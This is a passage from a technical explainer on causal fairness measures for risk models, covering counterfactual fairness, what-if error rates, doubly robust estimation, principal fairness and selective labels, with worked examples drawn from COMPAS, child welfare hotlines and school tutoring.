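Gaebler and colleagues got these estimates by fitting a linear model with features such as criminal history, the alleged offences, the place and time, and whether there was a weapon or camera footage. The data left out some things that prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence, so the researchers calculated how much the estimates could change if an omitted factor were as informative as a recorded one.

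A missing factor as informative as criminal history could not reverse the sign of the race estimate, but one as informative as the alleged offences could. The most extreme case they considered was a missing factor as informative as everything in the data except the alleged offences, and there the effect could exceed 13 points. It is hard to think of a missing factor that informative, and their model already predicts charging decisions well. The evidence weakly favours a small effect of perceived race at this stage in this county.

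A small effect at this stage is compatible with a large difference in who is charged. In 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, prosecutors charged black and white suspects at nearly the same rate. But 62 percent of the people they charged were black, far above the black share of the county's residents.

### One person's counterfactual

The quantities so far have been averages over many people. Counterfactual fairness is about what would have happened to a particular person, which even perfect data and a correct causal graph are sometimes not enough to determine.

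Let X(0) and X(1) be the values of a feature X that a person would have in groups 0 and 1, and let the prediction equal X. Suppose that both values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that their correlation is ρ, and that nothing confounds group membership. If ρ = 1, everyone would have the same value in either group. If ρ = 0, a person's value in one group would not help us predict their value in the other.

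The records contain X(0) for people in group 0 and X(1) for people in group 1. The bell curve for each group does not depend on ρ. Randomly assigning people to groups would produce the same two curves, because we would still observe only one value per person.

Consider a person in group 0 with X = 2. If this person were in the other group, their X would follow a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Suppose a college admits everyone with a prediction above 1.

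| ρ | Expected prediction in the other group | Chance of admission in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 16% |
| −1 | −2 | 0% |

The predictor is counterfactually fair if ρ = 1 and unfair otherwise, and no data could establish which. This is true even though the graph, A → X → Ŷ, has no missing arrow or unrecorded confounder. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* cites Plečko and Bareinboim for the general point that an accurate causal graph is often not enough to determine a counterfactual probability.

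The car insurance example of Kusner and colleagues had a definite answer because its equation, X = 2A + U, gives a driver the same aggression U in both groups. This amounts to assuming ρ = 1, which may be reasonable for aggression. But Silva warns that even experts can miss how much they assume by writing such an equation. Replacing the shared noise term with a separate one for each group can leave every experimental result unchanged and still change who counts as treated fairly.

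### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

The same example is relevant to Silva's dispute with Rosenblatt and Witter over whether the two standards are equivalent. The predictor satisfies demographic parity for every value of ρ, because both groups have the same bell curve of predictions. But it isn't counterfactually fair for every ρ, so demographic parity doesn't imply counterfactual fairness.

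Rosenblatt and Witter's proof, as Silva describes it, starts with a predictor that satisfies demographic parity, treats its output as an estimate of people's hidden traits, and then builds a new predictor from those traits. The new predictor looks counterfactually fair because it uses only "hidden traits". Silva's objection, which seems decisive, is that calling a quantity a hidden trait does not make it a cause of anything or show what value the person would have had in the other group.

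In the other direction, Silva agrees that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest case, where nothing confounds A and the predictor uses only noise terms such as U. This no longer holds when there are confounders. If the lender in the invented example used only region of birth, changing a person's group would not change whether they were flagged, so the model would be counterfactually fair. It would still flag group 1 more often, because more of its members come from the poorer region.

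The two standards coincide under strong enough assumptions. If X = A + U, and U has the same distribution in both groups, then X − A satisfies both. An analyst could find this predictor by looking only for demographic parity, but it would be counterfactually fair because of the equation. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023), Jacy Reese Anthis and Victor Veitch found that counterfactual fairness can match demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration, depending on whether the data suffer from measurement error, selection on the outcome or selection on the features. An analyst therefore has to know how the data were generated before replacing the causal measure with an observational one.

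Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, give a newer version of the link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. In their model, a student's coursework depends on sex, on an underlying ability V that is independent of sex, and on chance events such as a distracting neighbour. They show that counterfactual fairness in this model means demographic parity among students of the same ability, which is stricter than demographic parity overall.

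Generali Lince and colleagues avoid the problem of ρ by changing the question slightly. They construct a student's counterfactual by keeping the student's ability and redrawing the chance events, instead of asking how the same events would have turned out. We can learn the resulting distributions from the data if we know each student's ability. They make the strong assumption that a known formula recovers ability exactly from coursework and sex.

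### How much could a hidden cause change the answer?

If an assumption is doubtful, one can at least calculate how much the result changes when it fails. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* for the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used. Their basic model predicts earlier grades from race, and the entrance exam score from race and grades. In this model, the two error terms are independent, and a counterfactually fair predictor of first-year grades uses only these errors.

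They then supposed the errors have correlation p, for instance because some unrecorded advantage raises both results. For each value of p, they refitted the equations, calculated the grades and exam score each student would have had with a different race, and gave these to the predictor. Their measure of unfairness is the average squared change in the prediction.

Unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that the first jump reflects a slightly wrong model and the last rise a numerical problem. At every p, the supposedly fair predictor had a lower unfairness figure than two ordinary predictors, one of which used race. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, for the ordinary predictors, they measured how far the predictions were from those of the fair predictor rather than how much those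 predictions would change with race.

The p used by Kilbertus and colleagues also differs from ρ, because it is the correlation between the errors in two features of the same student, while ρ is the correlation between the values of one feature in two groups. Their equations give each student the same errors whatever their race, so the analysis still makes the assumption about ρ.

*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) instead puts limits on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The user chooses a number Γ that limits how strongly a hidden trait may be tied to group membership. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, if half of the people with a given background belong to a group, the trait can be between two thirds and four thirds as common in that group as among everyone with that background. For any Γ, the method finds the narrowest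 range certain to contain each effect.

In one test on simulated data, an ordinary predictor had a direct effect between 6 and 14 points, an indirect effect between −25 and −14 points, and a spurious effect between −2 and 1 points. These ranges are narrow enough to show that it treats the groups differently. A predictor trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding still had a direct effect of 5 to 6 points. Schröder and colleagues trained another predictor to keep the worst case small, and its direct effect was at most 1 point.

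The ranges contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough, and with real data nobody knows how large it needs to be. When Schröder and colleagues predicted prison sentences for drug offenders, their method removed most of the difference between white and non-white offenders, but they could not check this result because the true effect was unknown.

### Bounds without a limit on hidden causes

One can also report every value that fits the data and the graph, but this may not be informative. At the school with one tutor, none of the flagged boys might lose the flag as girls, or all of them might. If the model flagged 95 percent of each sex, at least 90 of every 95 flagged boys would keep the flag as girls, because only 5 in 100 boys could be unflagged as girls. Such bounds are informative mainly when nearly everyone gets the same prediction.

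Wu and colleagues worked out bounds for more complicated graphs in another paper of 2019, *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* covers a wider range of measures and applies them to COMPAS scores. Its method has three steps:

1. A search algorithm finds causal graphs that fit the independences in the data, and the researchers discard those that contradict background knowledge, such as graphs in which a criminal charge affects age.
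2. A sampling program generates thousands of causal models that match both the graph and the data.
3. The program calculates the effect in each model and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent.

The table shows the results for the chance of a score above 5, in percentage points. In each row, the three parts add up to the observed gap.

| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
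|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, compared with others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30, compared with under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men, compared with women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

For age, the intervals show the direction of the direct and indirect effects, but the size of the direct effect remains very uncertain because its interval is 42 points wide. For sex, the intervals don't even show the direction. The estimates are no more precise for people with particular features. Among women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two earlier offences, being a man would raise the chance of a high score by between 8 and 47 points. Among women with a felony charge and more than two earlier offences, it would lower the chance by between 2 and 41 points.

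The interval for race is only 4 points wide because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious part must equal the whole observed gap, so the interval is just that gap with a margin of error. Under this assumption, the scores would be counterfactually fair with respect to race, as Kusner and colleagues define it.

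The paper argues that a spurious effect should still count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score, because the algorithm may be using something like a postcode to infer race. It also warns that another search algorithm could have produced a different graph. The intervals contain 95 percent of the sampled models, not every model that fits, so they can be narrower than the full range of possibilities.

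### Averaging over uncertain graphs

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) use many graphs rather than choosing one. They resample the data, usually 100 times, run a search algorithm on each sample and keep every graph that fits. For each graph, they fit a set of equations and count how many people's predictions would switch if their group changed.

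The user can rule out some arrows in advance, and in a simulation this greatly changed the estimates. With no restrictions, a logistic regression switched 21 percent of negative predictions to positive, with an interval from 0 to 60 percent. When the researchers specified only that the protected attribute comes before the other two variables, the figure was 58 percent, with an interval from 50 to 67. When they instead ruled out an arrow from the attribute to one of those variables, it was 0.4 percent, with an interval from 0 to 7. The last two intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them must exclude the true value.

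Valério and colleagues also used the COMPAS data, but they trained their own models to predict reoffending instead of studying the commercial score. They specified that race, age and sex come before criminal history and the current charge, which left 352 possible graphs. Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, changing their race to black would have switched the prediction for between 27 and 42 percent, depending on the type of model. For one type, both ends of the interval were 28.8 percent.

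That interval has no width because it covers only disagreement among the graphs. Every graph assumes no hidden variables, and the equations are all linear. The analysis of the COMPAS scores allowed for hidden variables, and its intervals for age and sex were often more than 20 points wide.

The two studies also treat race differently. The graph for the COMPAS scores has no path from race through earlier offences to the score, while Valério and colleagues allow race to affect a person's criminal record and find that many predictions depend on race. An auditor choosing between these graphs would learn more from evidence about how Broward County police decide whom to arrest than from another analysis of the same records.

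## Asking what would happen under a different decision

A decision intervention changes a decision about a person while keeping their group the same. This matters because people use risk models to guide decisions, but they train the models on records that earlier decisions have affected.

Suppose the school with one tutor trains a new model on this year's exam results to choose whom to tutor next year. All 40 girls with weak marks failed, but only 20 of the 40 boys with weak marks did, because the tutor helped the other 20 pass. If the model can distinguish boys from girls, it will give these girls a 100 percent risk of failing and these boys a 50 percent risk, although all 80 would have failed without tutoring. If the school then tutored only the pupils with the highest predicted risk, it might stop tutoring the boys because this year's tutoring had lowered their predicted risk.

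A model trained this way estimates E[Y | X], the risk under the decisions people made in the past. Coston and colleagues point out that the school needs E[Y(0) | X], the risk if it does nothing. The two are equal if the decision doesn't affect the outcome, but schools, doctors and child welfare agencies intervene to change outcomes.

Giving the model the past decision D as an extra feature doesn't solve the problem, because the model then predicts how a tutored boy will do with his tutor. When Coston and colleagues tried this on simulated data, the model severely underestimated the untreated risk of people who had received treatment.

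### What-if error rates

The remedy is to compare predictions with what would have happened under a baseline decision, which is usually to do nothing. Each familiar measure has a version that uses Y(0) in place of Y:

```
What-if false positive rate:   P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 0)
What-if false negative rate:   P(Ŷ = 0 | Y(0) = 1)
What-if precision:             P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ = 1)
What-if calibration:           P(Y(0) = 1 | R = r) = r
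```

For the school's original model, which flagged 40 boys and 40 girls, the results are as follows.

| | Boys, observed | Girls, observed | Boys, what-if | Girls, what-if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who fail | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The observed 25-point gap in false positive rates disappears because the 20 boys whom the tutor helped pass no longer count as false positives.

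The fairness criteria change in the same way:

```
Counterfactual equalized odds:      Ŷ ⊥ A | Y(0)
Counterfactual predictive parity:   Y(0) ⊥ A | Ŷ
```

The school's model satisfies both criteria, as well as demographic parity. This is possible because boys and girls would fail at the same rate without tutoring. If those rates differed, the criteria would generally conflict as the observed ones do, because the same arithmetic applies to Y(0).

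The analyst has to choose the baseline. For college admissions, Nilforoshan and colleagues use Y(1), whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and apply the criteria to the decision D itself. Counterfactual predictive parity then means that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted is the same for every race. Even "no action" can be ambiguous. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which concerns medical risk models, distinguishes a patient's risk if untreated from the risk if the doctor does nothing. These could differ for a patient already taking a drug, who would have to stop taking it to count as untreated.

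Mishler and colleagues prefer counterfactual equalized odds to predictive parity because flags that satisfy it can lead to decisions that do too. Suppose judges rely only on the flag and on other information that, among people with the same Y(0), is unrelated to the flag and to race. If the flags satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, judges will then be equally likely to detain black and white defendants who would not reoffend. Predictive parity does not guarantee this. The assumption about what decision makers rely on is demanding, and the school does not meet it. Its flags satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, but half of the boys who needed a tutor got one and none of the girls did, because of the sports timetable.

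### Recovering Y(0) from the records

No school knows Y(0) for the pupils it tutored, so these measures depend on the three assumptions that connect what-if quantities to data:

```
Consistency:       Y = Y(0) when D = 0, and Y = Y(1) when D = 1
Exchangeability:   Y(0) ⊥ D | X
Positivity:        P(D = 1 | X) < 1
```

Two steps then replace the unknown quantity with one that an analyst can estimate:

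```
E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, D = 0]    by exchangeability
            = E[Y | X, D = 0]       by consistency
```

Positivity guarantees that somebody with features X went without the intervention, so that the last line has a value.

The school can therefore train its new model only on untutored pupils, and the model will learn a risk of 100 percent for both boys and girls with weak marks.

Coston and colleagues think exchangeability may be reasonable for child welfare hotlines, where screeners decide whether to investigate a call, because the data contain most of what the screeners use. They acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption. Positivity fails for calls so alarming that screeners always investigate. Using the same hotline's data, Mishler and colleagues removed the roughly 20 percent of calls with an estimated chance of investigation above 99 percent, since screeners don't need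 a risk score for those.

It might seem natural to test a model on the untreated people too, but they may not be typical. Screeners more often investigate families with a history of abuse, and the county has more information about such families, so a model may work better or worse for them than for the families it can be tested on. The error rates should cover everyone. Because Ŷ depends only on X, they can. Writing μ(X) for E[Y | X, D = 0],

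P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 1) = E[Ŷ × μ(X)] / E[μ(X)].

The true positive rate is the sum of the untreated risks, μ(X), of the people the model flagged, divided by the sum for everyone. The false positive rate uses 1 − μ(X) in place of μ(X).

### Doubly robust estimation

With many features, the analyst has to estimate μ(X) with a model, and errors in that model directly affect the error rates. An alternative is to model the decision. Let π(X) be the probability of treatment, P(D = 1 | X). If three quarters of a certain kind of pupil had a tutor, each untutored pupil of that kind can represent four pupils.

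A *doubly robust estimator* combines the two approaches. It replaces each person's unknown Y(0) with

μ̂(X) + (1 − D) / (1 − π̂(X)) × (Y − μ̂(X)),

where the hats mark estimates. The first term is the outcome model's prediction. The second corrects it using the model's errors on untreated people, weighted so that they represent everybody.

Suppose the tutor had room for 30 of the 40 flagged boys, and the other 10 all failed. The correct risk of failing without a tutor is 1 and the correct probability of tutoring is 0.75. The table shows what happens if one or both models wrongly give 0.5.

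| Failure risk μ̂ | Tutoring probability π̂ | Sum of predictions | Correction | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.5 (wrong) | 40 | 10 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.75 (right) | 20 | 10 × 4 × 0.5 = 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 (wrong) | 20 | 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 10 | 30 |

If either model is correct, the estimate is the right answer of 40. By that estimate, none of the flagged boys would have passed without a tutor, so the boys' what-if false positive rate is zero, the same as the girls'. The observed gap, with 30 boys tutored, was 33 points. If both models are wrong, the estimate leaves 10 apparent false positives among the 70 boys expected to pass, which is a gap of 14 points.

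The doubly robust method also helps when both models are slightly wrong, as they usually are. If μ̂ is 0.9 and π̂ is 0.7, the outcome model alone gives 36 failures and weighting alone gives about 33, but the doubly robust estimate is 39.3. The method helps because its error depends on the product of the two models' errors, as Mishler and colleagues prove for their what-if error rates. An analyst can therefore fit both models with flexible machine learning methods, whose estimates converge slowly as the data grows, and still get reliable confidence intervals under fairly mild conditions. To avoid overfitting, the analyst fits the models on one part of the data and computes the averages on another.

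If exchangeability fails, both models could fit the records perfectly and the doubly robust estimate could still be wrong.

### When equal observed rates imply equal what-if rates

An auditor can't rely on the observed measure to estimate the what-if measure, because the two can differ widely. Suppose that 40 of 100 boys and 20 of 100 girls would fail without help, and tutoring prevents 20 of the boys' failures. The records show 20 failures in each group, so the groups look equally in need even though twice as many boys as girls need help.

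Coston and colleagues prove exactly when such a mismatch cannot happen. Assume that the observed outcome rates are equal across groups, and that in each group some people with each value of Y(0) went untreated. Then the what-if rates are equal if and only if, for each outcome y and group a,

```
P(D = 1, Y(1) = y) − P(D = 1, Y(1) = y | a)
   = P(Y(0) = y) × [P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y) − P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y, a)]
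```

The left side measures how far group a differs from the whole population in the share of people who were treated and had outcome y. The right side measures how far the group differs from the population in the chance of treatment among people who would have had outcome y without treatment. In the example, where y is failing, the left side is zero because every tutored pupil passes. The right side is nonzero because the tutor reached half of the boys who needed him and none of the girls.

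The equation holds if treatment is independent of group among people with the same Y(0), and if treatment and Y(1) together are independent of group. The theorem for predictive parity is the same, except that every condition applies among people with the same prediction.

For equalized odds, the conditions that Coston and colleagues show to be sufficient are stricter:

```
Y ⊥ A
Y(0) ⊥ A
D ⊥ A | Ŷ, Y(0)
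(Y(1), Ŷ, D) ⊥ A
```

The last line alone requires equal flag rates, equal treatment rates and equal outcomes under treatment. A setting that met all four conditions would have few disparities to audit. The conditions are not necessary, since the numbers could balance without them, but there is no general reason to expect that. These theorems are about the potential outcomes themselves, so they are true whether or not exchangeability holds.

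The conditions can also fail when boys and girls have equal access to help. Coston and colleagues describe a second school, where tutoring takes place at lunchtime, so girls can attend, and teachers assign it without regard to sex. Unknown to the teachers, the tutor helps only boys. If half of the flagged pupils of each sex get tutoring, 20 boys and 40 girls fail, as at the first school. The records of sex, flag and exam result are identical at both schools, so no one could tell from them whether the girls need access to the tutor, as at the first school, or a different tutor, as at the second.

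### Testing the measures on simulated data

Checking what-if measures against the truth requires data in which both potential outcomes are known. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same distribution of untreated risk. Treatment cut everyone's risk by 90 percent, but 71 percent of one group received it, compared with 40 percent of the other. Without treatment, 40 percent of people would have had the bad outcome, but it appeared in 17 percent of the records.

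A model trained only on untreated people predicted Y(0), the outcome without treatment, better than a model trained on all the recorded outcomes, but it scored lower when evaluated against recorded outcomes. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the models' true performance.

They then applied a standard correction that adjusts scores to equalize observed error rates. Because the model gives a score rather than just a flag, the false negative rate here is the average of one minus the score among people with the bad outcome.

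| False negative rate | Group treated more often | Group treated less often |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| What-if, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| What-if, after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The correction removed an observed gap of 2 points but created a what-if gap of 6 points. It also made the model worse at detecting need in both groups, with a larger decline in the group that had received less treatment. A related method, which reweights the training data until observed outcome rates match, also created a gap between what-if rates that had been equal.

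The damage from the correction depends on the setting. When treatment still cut risk by 90 percent but access differed less, the what-if gap after correction was 3 points. When treatment cut risk by only 70 percent, the gap was 1 point. Observed measures are therefore most misleading when treatment is very effective and unevenly distributed.

### Child welfare calls

Coston and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on over 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The baseline decision is not to investigate, and the outcome is another call about the family within six months. Earlier work had predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home. Placement cannot be used to estimate Y(0) because it is recorded only after an investigation.

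The model trained on recorded outcomes looked better when judged against those outcomes. The two models looked about equally good on calls that nobody investigated. In the doubly robust evaluation, the Y(0) model was better at separating high from low risks and was better calibrated.

The evaluation method also changed the conclusion about race. When compared with recorded outcomes, the Y(0) model seemed poorly calibrated by race, because screeners were more likely to investigate calls about black families and investigation reduced later risk. The same model was well calibrated for both black and white families under the doubly robust estimates, while the other model underestimated risk for both.

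Nobody can look up the true Y(0) in real data, so the researchers looked for other evidence. Social workers decide whether to investigate, then whether to offer services, and then whether to remove a child from home. If they are reasonably good at judging danger, cases that get further through this sequence should have higher risk scores. The Y(0) model's scores followed this pattern, but the other model gave more high scores to calls that screeners had dismissed than to any other group. If half of all calls were investigated, as they are now, the other model would have missed nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, while the Y(0) model would have caught 73 percent of them.

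The next table gives each model's AUROC for predicting two later decisions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Later decision | Trained on recorded outcomes | Trained to predict Y(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Placement outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Acceptance for services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

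The model trained on recorded outcomes did worse than guessing. A likely reason is that signs of serious danger prompted effective help, so families with those signs had fewer later calls and looked safe.

This evidence is fairly persuasive because neither model was trained on placements or services. But it relies on social workers judging danger well. If they misjudge some families, predictions that match their judgments may be wrong too. A second call is also an imperfect sign of danger, since somebody has to notice a problem and report it.

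### Correcting an existing model

Mishler and colleagues calculate how a model that satisfies observed equalized odds could harm the pupils it is meant to help. In their example, 40 percent of a minority group and 20 percent of the majority would fail without a tutor. Among these pupils, the school already tutors 60 percent of those in the minority and 40 percent of those in the majority. In both groups, the model flags 80 percent of pupils who fail and 10 percent of pupils who pass.

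Suppose tutoring always works. The minority pupils who needed a tutor and had one all pass, so the model flags only 10 percent of them. Altogether it flags 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38 percent of the minority pupils who need a tutor, compared with 52 percent for the majority. If the school then tutored only the pupils the model flags, it would reach 38 percent of the minority pupils in need, down from 60. This share falls below 60 percent whenever tutoring works for more than about half of those who need it.

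To avoid this, they adapt the method that Hardt and colleagues developed for observed equalized odds. The method changes a person's flag at random, with a separate probability for each of the four combinations of group and original flag. Each group's what-if error rates are linear in these probabilities, so linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the values that give the fewest errors while keeping the gaps between groups within a chosen limit. The user doesn't need access to the original model's internals.

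Mishler and colleagues tried this on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants, with a limit of 5 points on each gap. They counted defendants as released if they left jail within three days.

| | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-if false positive rate | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| What-if false negative rate | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

The correction changed 9 percent of all flags and raised the share of wrong predictions from 36 to 39 percent. It changed 9 percent of black defendants' high-risk flags to low risk and 23 percent of white defendants' low-risk flags to high risk. The false positive rates therefore converged mainly because more white defendants who would not reoffend got a high-risk flag. Anyone worried about needless detention might well reject the correction for that reason.

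The what-if false positive rates before correction are close to the observed rates of 45 and 23 percent that ProPublica reported. Accounting for detention apparently makes little difference, but the estimates adjust only for sex, age group, earlier offences and severity of charge. Mishler and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS from them.

Their work on the child welfare data exposed another weakness. The method flagged almost nobody when they weighted false positives more than 1.5 times as heavily as false negatives, and it flagged everybody when they weighted false negatives more than twice as heavily as false positives. Both results satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, since a model that treats everyone alike has the same error rates in every group, but neither is useful to a call screener.

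A method that uses only a group and a flag has little information. *FADE* (2021) therefore builds a new predictor as a weighted combination of existing and newly trained ones, and can target observed criteria, what-if criteria or both. On the COMPAS data, it substantially improved both fairness and accuracy.

### Principal fairness

Counterfactual equalized odds treats all pupils who would fail without a tutor as alike. But some of them might pass with one, and others might fail anyway. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that a fair decision should take account of both potential outcomes:

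```
Principal fairness:   D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1)
```

People with the same pair of potential outcomes form a *principal stratum*. There are four strata when a judge decides whether to detain or release defendants. The table gives Imai and Jiang's invented numbers for two groups of 500.

| Stratum | New crime if released | New crime if detained | Group 1 detained | Group 2 detained | Rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
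| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |

The judge satisfies principal fairness but fails the observed criteria. The judge detains 50 percent of group 1 and 44 percent of group 2. Among the detained, 60 percent of group 1 and 45 percent of group 2 commit a new crime. Among those who commit a new crime, 60 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 2 had been detained.

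The judge also fails counterfactual equalized odds. Of the people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in group 1, or 66 percent, and 160 of 260 in group 2, or 62 percent. The rates differ because group 1 has more dangerous people, whom the judge detains more often than preventable ones.

Imai and Jiang prove that principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if Y(1) is independent of group among people with the same Y(0). For example, the two criteria would be identical if nobody could commit a crime in detention.

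Principal fairness also neither implies nor follows from counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it. In another example from Imai and Jiang, a feature X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a person with X = x belongs to group 1 with probability x, and each stratum is equally common in both groups. A judge who detains everyone with X of at least 0.4 satisfies counterfactual fairness, because changing a person's group would not change the decision. However, this judge violates principal fairness by detaining 84 percent of group 1 and 36 percent of group 0 in every stratum. Raising the threshold to 0.8 for group 1 alone lowers that group's rate to 36 percent, which satisfies principal fairness. The new rule violates counterfactual fairness, because a person with X = 0.5 would be released in group 1 and detained in group 0.

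The class next door, where the tutor is effective only with boys, shows a limitation of principal fairness. Its flagged boys would pass with tutoring and its flagged girls would fail either way, so no stratum contains both. The school could tutor every flagged boy and no girls and still satisfy principal fairness. This arrangement would violate counterfactual equalized odds applied to the tutoring decision. Whether it is fair depends partly on whether the school could find a tutor who helps girls, which neither criterion measures.

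Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, address part of this problem by separating fairness in decisions from fairness in the outcomes that follow. A training programme may admit two groups equally, yet one may benefit less because of problems with transport or childcare. In data from one such programme, they found that one demographic group was nearly 20 percent less likely than another to get an internship. They look for decision rules that balance both kinds of fairness against the total benefit. This balance matters because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that imposing criteria like principal fairness almost always leads to a policy that everyone with certain common preferences would reject in favour of another.

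### Estimating principal fairness

Principal fairness takes more to estimate because it involves Y(1) as well as Y(0). Imai and Jiang assume exchangeability for both, and also *monotonicity*, which here means that detention never causes a crime. There is then no backlash stratum. Let m₀ and m₁ be a group's estimated crime rates if the judge released everyone or detained everyone. The strata have these shares:

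```
Safe:          1 − m₀
Preventable:   m₀ − m₁
Dangerous:     m₁
```

The detention rate in the preventable stratum is (m₀ − P(Y = 1)) / (m₀ − m₁), calculated separately for each group. The numerator is the share of people whose crimes detention prevented, and the denominator is the share whose crimes it could have prevented. The same formula applies to tutoring. The boys at the first school have m₀ = 0.4, m₁ = 0 and an observed failure rate of 0.2, so half of those whom tutoring could help received it. For girls, m₁ cannot be estimated from the records because none had a tutor.

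A randomised experiment can replace the assumption of exchangeability, but it may leave a wide range of possible answers. In *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025) studied Dutch teachers who recommend pupils for harder or easier secondary schools. If a pupil's test score reaches a cut-off, the teacher must consider recommending a harder track. The researchers compared pupils exactly at the cut-off with those one point below, assuming that chance decided which side they fell on.

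Pupils at the cut-off were 4.4 percentage points more likely to complete a harder track. On the researchers' assumptions, these extra pupils were "helpable", meaning they would complete a harder track only if a teacher recommended it. But teachers may not have upgraded many other helpable pupils. The helpable share could be from 4 to 68 percent, so the test scores led teachers to upgrade between 6.5 and 100 percent of helpable pupils. Teachers also upgraded at least 7 percent of pupils who could not complete a harder track.

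Ichino and colleagues found that access to test scores made recommendations fairer to immigrant pupils and those of low socio-economic status, by making them more likely to be recommended for a harder track they could complete. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes a similar comparison for judges, measuring the largest difference between groups within each stratum when judges see a risk score and when they don't.

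### Small and unexpected groups

Even when the assumptions hold, estimates for small groups can be too noisy to use. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) reduces the noise by sharing information across groups and adding outside data that contain people's features and group membership but no outcomes or predictions. The method was applied to a hospital system's COVID-19 risk model.

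An auditor may also fail to think of the group for which a model works badly. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search for such groups with an "unfairness tree". They compute doubly robust estimates of Y(0). Then, for each feature, such as age, they order people from lowest to highest and track how quickly the estimated outcomes and the predicted risks accumulate. If the model underestimates older patients' risk, those patients will account for a larger share of the estimated deaths than of the predicted risk. The algorithm splits the data on the feature with the strongest evidence of a mismatch, then repeats the search within each part. Other versions look for differences in what-if true positive rates or precision.

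Neher and Wolfson tested six models that predict death after a heart attack, using data from a large clinical trial. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance. The method compares shares, so a model that doubled everyone's predicted risk would pass. They warn that a difference in performance is not necessarily unfair, since that depends on how doctors use the model and how large the difference is.

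The doubly robust estimates behind the tree still require exchangeability. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) replaces that assumption with a limit on how strongly hidden factors can influence treatment. In simulations with hidden confounding, this approach reduced calibration error by up to 28.9 percent compared with a doubly robust method, provided the researchers set the limit close to the true strength of the confounding.

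## When outcomes are missing or the reasons for decisions are hidden

A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have fled, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call such records *selective labels* because they show the outcome only for people who received a particular decision. Let D = 1 be the decision that hides Y(0), whether that means tutoring a pupil, refusing a loan or detaining a defendant.

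*Hidden confounding*, a separate problem, arises when the decision-maker relied on something that is related to the outcome but missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court. If a bank decides using only a formula based on recorded features, its data has selective labels but no hidden confounding, and an analyst can estimate the missing repayments from approved applicants with the same features. If a loan officer also interviews people, the approved applicants may be safer than rejected applicants with identical files, and the analyst can't tell from the files how much safer they are.

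### Error rates from a bank that chose its borrowers

Selective labels can distort a fairness measure even when nothing is hidden. In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 100 people who would repay a loan, 50 with strong credit records and 50 with weak ones. A bank approved everyone with a strong record, but among those with weak records it approved 40 people in group 0 and 10 in group 1. It now tests a model that approves only people with strong records.

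| People who would repay | Group 0 approved by the model | Group 1 approved by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
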